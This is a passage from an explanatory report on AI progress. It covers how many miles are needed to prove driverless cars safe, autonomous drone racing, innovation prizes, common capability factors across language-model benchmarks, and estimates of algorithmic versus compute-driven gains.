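But this works only if there are no deaths, including those caused by other drivers. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. One death raises the required distance to 431 million miles, and two raise it to 572 million. Waymo considers its mileage too low to test fatal crashes separately.

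A modest improvement is much harder to prove. Let H be the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, this formula gives 11.2 billion miles. It is unreliable for much safer fleets, which have too few deaths, so the third row below comes from calculating the probability of each number of deaths directly. The times assume 4 million miles a week, Waymo's approximate pace according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

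| Case | Miles needed | Time from zero |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 272 million | 1.3 years |
| One death | 431 million | 2.1 years |
| True rate 80% lower, 87% chance of proving it | 572 million | 2.7 years |
| True rate 20% lower, 80% chance of proving it | 11.2 billion | 54 years |

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take about 12 years to cover the first distance. They concluded in 2016 that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Waymo has mostly gathered its evidence after release.

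The national death rate is also an imperfect standard because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, and it changes over time. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.73 for 1994. Waymo's software changes too, so its total combines the records of many versions.

### Why progress was slow

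The reliability that driving requires probably explains most of the delay. An image classifier that is wrong 4% of the time can match a trained human, but a car that drives 99.99% of its miles without a crash still crashes about once every 10,000 miles. Average drivers go about fifty times as far between crashes. The contests of 2005 and 2007 showed that vehicles could usually drive well, and companies then had to eliminate increasingly rare failures.

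Many of these failures arise in rare situations. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, so they would have met a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once in six years. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week meets one about four times a week. Some situations still cause trouble at that scale. A headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods. In unusual situations, the cars can also request information from a person working remotely, which Waymo says has helped it expand.

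Learning from these failures is dangerous because a car's mistake can kill, whereas AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of practice games without harming anyone. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) compares driverless cars to teenagers, who need practice to become good drivers but endanger others while practicing. A single crash can also stop the practice. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks.

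Simulation avoids the danger, but a traffic simulator has to predict how people will react to the car, whereas a Go simulator needs only the rules. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator designed to imitate natural traffic. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware, a free driving system, had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The software had perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so poor vision did not cause the crashes. Either the software handled other drivers badly or the simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, and the crash rate alone cannot show which.

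Missing methods probably also delayed progress. Google started its project three years before AlexNet, when programs were still poor at recognising objects in photographs, and a car in a city must recognise pedestrians and cyclists. This would explain slow progress in the early years, but not the decade or so between AlexNet and a service in several cities. Companies could pay for more cars and test miles during that decade, but they could not make rare events happen more often per mile.

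### Drone racing

Drone racing is also physical, but it avoids most of these problems. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera, and the fastest wins. The course is fixed, a crash damages only the drone, and simulators can reproduce the flight closely.

In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding it for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, with a penalty for crashing. Training took less than an hour on one workstation. To make the simulator more realistic, they recorded a few real flights and measured the simulator's errors in modelling the drone's motion and its estimates of its own position. They added these errors to the simulator and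 trained Swift a little further.

Swift raced three champions who had practised on the course for a week. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a contest for autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi and then beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League.

A racing drone can win while being far too unreliable for a road. Swift lost ten of its 25 races, eight of them because it hit a gate or its opponent. Each race covered about 225 metres, so those eight collisions happened in less than six kilometres of racing. Swift also took no account of its opponent's position, which a car could not do in traffic. The contrast with driverless cars therefore supports two explanations, that Swift had an accurate simulator and that racing requires less reliability, but it can't show how much each contributed.

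### What prizes add

DARPA (2014) says the effect of its challenges on driverless cars "isn't easy to quantify". The 2005 race did attract new people, since 160 of its 195 applicants had not entered the year before. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 semi-finalist teams, so the prize came to less than $2,000 per person. Publicity, curiosity and sponsors must have mattered more than the chance of winning it.

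Research on older prizes has found a similar pattern. In 2012 the economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The prizes attracted entrants and were associated with better patents, and medals had more effect than money. The society chose some categories by a fixed rotation, so the prizes are less likely to have simply followed fields that were already advancing. But they could still have drawn some work away from other categories. The economic historian Zorina Khan is more sceptical, arguing that judges often rewarded inventions for reasons unrelated to their value.

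In 2011 Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found in 9,661 software contests that extra competitors reduced the effort each person made but raised the chance of an exceptional solution. The second effect mattered most when nobody knew which approach would work. This fits the desert races, where most teams failed and a few succeeded.

The Netflix Prize shows how a contest can redirect effort towards whatever it measures. In 2006 the film company offered $1 million for predicting customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own program did. The best team reached 8.43% after about a year, but the last 1.6 percentage points took almost two more years. Netflix adopted two methods from the first year but never used the winning combination, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

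Recent AI prizes have had mixed effects. The Vesuvius Challenge, launched in 2023, published X-ray scans of ancient scrolls that were too fragile to open. Within a year, three students had recovered passages of Greek text and won $700,000. A university group had already worked towards this for about twenty years, so the prize probably sped up the final step. In 2024 the ARC Prize offered more than $1 million for programs that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, and the best score on its hidden test rose from 33% to 55.5%. The prize drew people to the problem, but a company with other reasons to improve its models scored higher. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on a similar hidden test, outside the contest and with much more compute than its rules allowed.

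Judges could check the results of all these contests quickly. DARPA could see within two days which vehicles had crossed the desert, but judges for a prize based on a lower death rate would have to wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

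## Language models: one training run that raised many skills

Driverless-car companies had to collect most of their data themselves, and it was useful only for driving. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, such as textbooks, court rulings, computer code and records of chess games. One training run on this text improves a model's skill in law, mathematics, programming and many other fields at once. AI therefore crossed much of the human range in several fields within a few years, even though nobody had built a system specifically for most of them.

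### Learning from the next word

In pretraining, a language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over trillions of tokens.

Suppose a passage reads "17 × 24 =" and the answer is a single token. A model that can predict only that the answer has three digits spreads its probability evenly over 900 numbers, so p is 1/900 and the penalty is 6.8. A model that can multiply puts nearly all the probability on 408, and the penalty falls almost to zero. Learning to multiply therefore lowers the average penalty if the text contains enough such problems, and nobody has to decide to teach it. The same applies to translation when a French sentence is printed beside its English original,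 and to programming when a line of code follows a comment describing it.

Skills can improve together in two ways. The training text may contain examples of thousands of tasks, so that a bigger model trained on more of it gets better at each one separately. Or learning one task may help with another, which is called transfer. For example, keeping track of who "she" refers to helps a model predict both witness statements and detective stories. Either way, skills that no team targeted improve too. Skills with few examples in the text should lag, much as the board-game networks of Neumann and Gros learned common positions better than rare ones.

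GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got about 44% of the questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 got 86% in 2023. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, exams written for people.

| Examination | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam for lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| Mathematics section of the GRE, for graduate school (130 to 170) | 147 | 163 |
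| Advanced high-school calculus (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Advanced high-school English literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI had not trained the models specifically for these exams. GPT-4 did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions before and after its extra training on human feedback, so most of its skill at exams probably came from pretraining. But the gains were uneven, and the literature mark did not change.

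By late 2026 the best models were scoring near the maximum on many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on an ordinary computer. Whole pieces of office work are harder for models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, and the two leading models averaged 65%. In a later round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

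### One factor behind many scores

If one training run raises many skills, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on others. Researchers test this with a method from intelligence testing. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats the tasks as test items and the models as the people taking the test. In its simplest form, called principal component analysis, the method works like this:

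1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to the same average and the same spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component, or loosely the common factor.
4. Check whether it explains more of the variance than the first component of a random table of the same size.

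If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variance. For five benchmarks, that is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 84% if every correlation is 0.8.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to models that had only been pretrained. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used finished models from several companies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest sample of the three.

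| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

For comparison, a single factor usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance in people's intelligence test scores. On Krakauer's factor, rescaled so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-3.5 scores 14 and GPT-4 scores 58.

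Ruan and colleagues also used the factor to accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would do at multi-step tasks, such as using software tools. They based the forecast on simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5.

Few models have taken the same tests, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

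score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for images. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fixes the scale with D = 0 and α = 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

The formula gives each model only one number, so it would fit the scores poorly if skills rose and fell independently. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

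Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), only the first factor explains more variation than would be expected from random data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two are needed for its 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four, which improve at different rates as models grow. The disagreement is partly about method. Many analysts rotate their factors to make them easier to interpret, but *One Capability or Many?* points out that a common kind of rotation spreads a strong general factor over several others.

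### Why a common factor need not be a common cause

One factor can explain most of the variance in models' scores even if no skill helps another. For example, five teams might each improve a different, unrelated skill by one point a year. In a sample of models whose release dates have a standard deviation of two years, the dates would contribute a variance of 4 to each score. If independent luck with a standard deviation of one point adds a variance of 1 to each score, any two skills have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. By the formula above, one factor then explains 84% of the variance.

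Real benchmark data have this problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. It warns that benchmarks correlate more strongly when they cover models from many years, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that laboratories train with the known benchmarks in mind. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to human intelligence tests in 1916. He argued that scores can correlate merely because each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them.

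Comparing models of similar age removes some of the effect of time. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The factor was strongest in a period of just over a year, so release dates cannot fully explain it. Four models are too few to establish that it later declined, though the apparent decline coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which gained most in mathematics and science. With only four models, the first factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the skills are unrelated, and by chance it usually explains a good deal more.

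Ruan and colleagues have better evidence for a common cause, because they also compared models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Within each family, the general factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained over 90% of its variance. A developer does not usually target mathematics in the large version of a model and ignore it in the small one, so a single input, more compute used on the same kind of text, raised many skills together. The comparison can't show whether learning one skill helped the models learn others or whether they learned each skill independently.

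### Where the skills came apart

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's skill by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from Tesla's driving software.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
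|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Tesla's slow progress is weak evidence about transfer, because its software is not a language model. The gap in computer use is better evidence. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap takes about 23 months to close, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was two years behind. Computer use seems to be improving at the same rate from a later start. People rarely write down where they move the mouse, so web text would give models little practice at moving it, and the OSWorld paper traces 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks.

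These estimates are rough because METR had to guess many of the human times and OSWorld was one of only two tests of computer use. Even in software, METR's best-measured field, its January 2026 note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. That 11-fold range is still much smaller than the gap for computer use.

The leading models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small. According to Epoch AI, the overall record rose from 150 to about 162 in the ten months to June 2026, so six points is about five months of progress. The choice of tests also matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first on Terminal-Bench,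 where models work through a computer's command line. The mathematics and software scores also cannot show whether one field has advanced faster over the years, because Epoch AI's method forces them to grow at the same overall pace (*Domain-specific ECI*).

Models from different companies can have lasting differences in their strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, in most generations, Claude models have done better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores predict. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found the same profile, though it was not designed to test for it. After removing the general factor, which explained only about half the variance in that sample, it found a second factor on which models scored higher if they were good at long computer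 tasks and lower if they were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second factor were all versions of Claude. The factor was barely stronger than chance would produce, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming.

Anthropic's weakness in mathematics then disappeared quickly. Its Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% that June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The speed suggests deliberate work on mathematics, but Fable 5 was also stronger in general.

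Results from small models also suggest that developers targeted particular skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on a public ranking of open models, small models rival large ones more often in pure mathematics than in tests that also need wide knowledge. Developers can apparently train a small model to reason through contest problems, but it has less room to store facts. This evidence is observational, because the ranking depends on which models developers chose to submit.

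### Transfer, targeting or leaked tests

Three explanations remain for why many skills improved together. Pretraining may have improved them all at once, laboratories may have worked on each one separately, or the training data may have included the test questions.

Leaked test questions inflate some scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites studies that found test questions in training data, and others showing that reworded questions get past filters that match text. Leaks could also create a common factor, since larger models memorise more of every test. Careful developers therefore check for similar meaning as well as similar wording, as *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) did when it compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions. New questions are a safer check, and OpenAI built a hacking test from material dated June to August 2026 because its models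 might have read about older software flaws. Leaks cannot explain the whole rise, because GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics whose solutions were not in any training text.

Transfer and targeting are harder to tell apart. Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs every task, and a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

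Up to GPT-4, developers mostly added compute and text, and skills improved in fields that nobody had targeted. Pretraining on web text therefore explains the joint rise up to about 2023 better than targeted training does. Since late 2024, laboratories have trained reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and bought practice material for particular industries. Over the same period, the leading models have developed different strengths and weaknesses, which a single underlying ability would not produce. Targeted training has probably contributed a growing share of the improvement since about 2023.

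Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, checking whether performance on a benchmark for something unusual follows the general factor. The strategy video game *Slay the Spire* might qualify. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. That would be strong evidence for transfer if no laboratory had trained its models on the game, but outsiders cannot check what the training data contained.

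## Language models: the shares of compute, algorithms and data

Within a family of language models, more training compute improved many skills at once. Newer models also differed from older ones in design, training methods and training text, and these changes reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The largest gains may also have depended on the growth of compute.

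### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure better methods by the compute they save. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the training compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. A developer who trains with it on 10²² FLOP has 3 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute, meaning the amount the old method would have needed to match that performance.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next token in standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted a formula to the average penalty, or loss:

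loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and t is time in years. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) increase the effective number of weights and tokens as methods improve. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if actual compute stays constant. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

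Extending the trend over 2014–2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounted for 58% of that growth.

Ho and colleagues also averaged over the possible orders of the changes, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition, and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger networks and more text, and 5 to 40% to better methods. Methods account for 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

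The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, that all developers have equally good methods at any time, and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The data can hardly test the last assumption, because versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well. Ho and colleagues also warn that no models in their data directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

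Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the second assumption. If the developers with the most text also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the text, and so underestimates progress. If developers with better methods instead use less text, the fit underestimates the benefit of text and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the fit estimated true progress of 45% a year as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

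The common worry that richer laboratories also have better methods is therefore a reason to think progress was faster than estimated, but Whitfill's one piece of evidence suggests it was slower. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for text, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so their estimate could be nine times too high, and a halving time of eight months would become about six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

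### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

| Modern part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's signals before each step, not after it | 1.87 |
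| AdamW, a method of adjusting the weights, instead of a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different response function for the neurons | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than predicted. Replacing four parts at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but raised it by a factor of only 1.33. The full set of changes, including the switch from an older type of network, gave the 7.9-fold reduction in compute mentioned earlier, against a predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original.

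They did not test every improvement. Published estimates for others are a factor of up to 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token, about 3 for better text, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by all three factors gives 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### A lead that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from the Transformer, which replaced a network called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can refer back directly to each earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a line to each, where C is training compute:

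- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Excess loss is the loss above 1.9, the assumed minimum for any model on this text. The Transformer's excess loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Multiplying its compute by 10 lowers its excess loss by the same factor as multiplying the LSTM's compute by about 24, since 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. The Transformer's lead therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the lead was 7.9-fold at an excess loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5.

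A gain that grows with compute is called scale-dependent. The modern parts in the table above seem to give about the same gain at every scale, since the original and modern Transformers have nearly equal exponents.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent gain, which came from a better rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. The rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 put too much extra compute into size. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases size and text in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at moderate scales, but the older one wastes more and more compute as training runs grow.

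Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, these results give a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, each share is a ratio of logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1,300 is 7.17 and that of 3,360 is 8.12, so the two changes account for 88% of the total gain, as the paper states.

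This changes what a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means. A laboratory could adopt the best available Transformer and then change only its compute, increasing it about fourfold a year. Its methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against the same Transformer. Ho and colleagues' formula would count that 63% as new methods, because it attributes to methods any improvement over time that actual compute doesn't explain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade at a constant 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

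### How far the lines can be extended

The experiments used at least 10,000 times less compute than the 2023 models to which the results are extrapolated, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, instead of 3,360, even if both lines still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 lies within that range, so the rough agreement between the studies is weak evidence for either. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these variants.

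Older results support part of the extension. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the translation tests in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer to calculate its gain in compute efficiency. The best earlier English-to-French model had needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a Transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23 times. A second comparison gave about 50. Extending the fitted lines to the compute of 2017 gives 77, higher but of the same order of magnitude. No similar check exists for 2023, because nobody was still training LSTMs on that scale.

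The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers took years to learn how to scale up Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling up LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent.

Scale dependence could also be stronger than the paper suggests. The paper treats mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the estimates disagree, the gain grew with compute in both studies.

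### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same text, so their experiments could not detect the effect of better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data produced much of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, although the two open models have almost the same design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of model-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge adds that Surge AI and Scale AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories.

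Millidge based this judgement on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran such a test using a published design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newer data alone gave a 12-fold compute gain and the newer designs alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Once the newer design was in place, the newer data added about 4-fold instead of 12-fold. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made attributes about 70% of the joint gain to data and about 30% to design. Patel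 and Han still describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a design effect explained 88% of the variance in scores.

The result depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and medical papers, did worse than an older set of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han suspect that much of the Pile did not help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The collections might have ranked differently on programming tests.

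They also give two reasons why data may matter less for the largest models. A small network has little spare capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scales but did harm with enough compute. Newer designs also kept very large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible to use more compute. A compute-equivalent gain does not capture this benefit.

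The evidence for data is therefore good for small models and uncertain for large ones. *The Price of Progress* and other work on recent models, discussed below, also count gains from data as algorithmic progress, so they do not show how much data contributed. In an overview for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives one argument for data that applies to large models: capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on rising compute.

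Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and by 2026 the open project nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips. Only the total is measured, and the factors are guesses chosen to fit it.

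### Yearly rates since 2023

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the price of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, the paper took the trend for open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided it by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

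This matches the 3-fold a year that people usually quote from Ho and colleagues, but probably by coincidence, because this figure is for running a model and theirs is for training one. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, models became cheaper to run mainly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation lowers the price of an answer but does not make the larger model cheaper to train.

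In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

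The figures for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much lower estimated compute, but methods had not improved that much in a week. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that used compute inefficiently, accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold a year, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median is the safer figure because single models affect it less.

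Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Recent models also reason for longer before answering, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute at test time.

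Other estimates fall in between. In their 2025 work on a common benchmark scale, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 6-fold a year. A cruder direct comparison gave about 10-fold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The researchers had too few models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Pretraining to a fixed loss | about 3 |
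| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Running a model at a fixed score, after removing hardware and competition | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate of 2025 | Training to a fixed capability | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Scher, 2023–2025 | Catching up with an earlier model's score | 16 to 60 |
| Scher's overall judgement | Catching up | 20 (2 to 200) |
| Ho's best guess in the overview | All training, including after pretraining | 10 (2 to 50) |

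Ho gives the last range an 80% chance of containing the true rate and says the guess might change from day to day. According to the overview, such a rate would also be strange over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would imply a million-fold gain between them, although their designs are not very different. Better data and scale-dependent gains could each explain part of this, but Ho is not convinced that they explain all of it.

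### Why the shares overlap

The usual split treats capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two.

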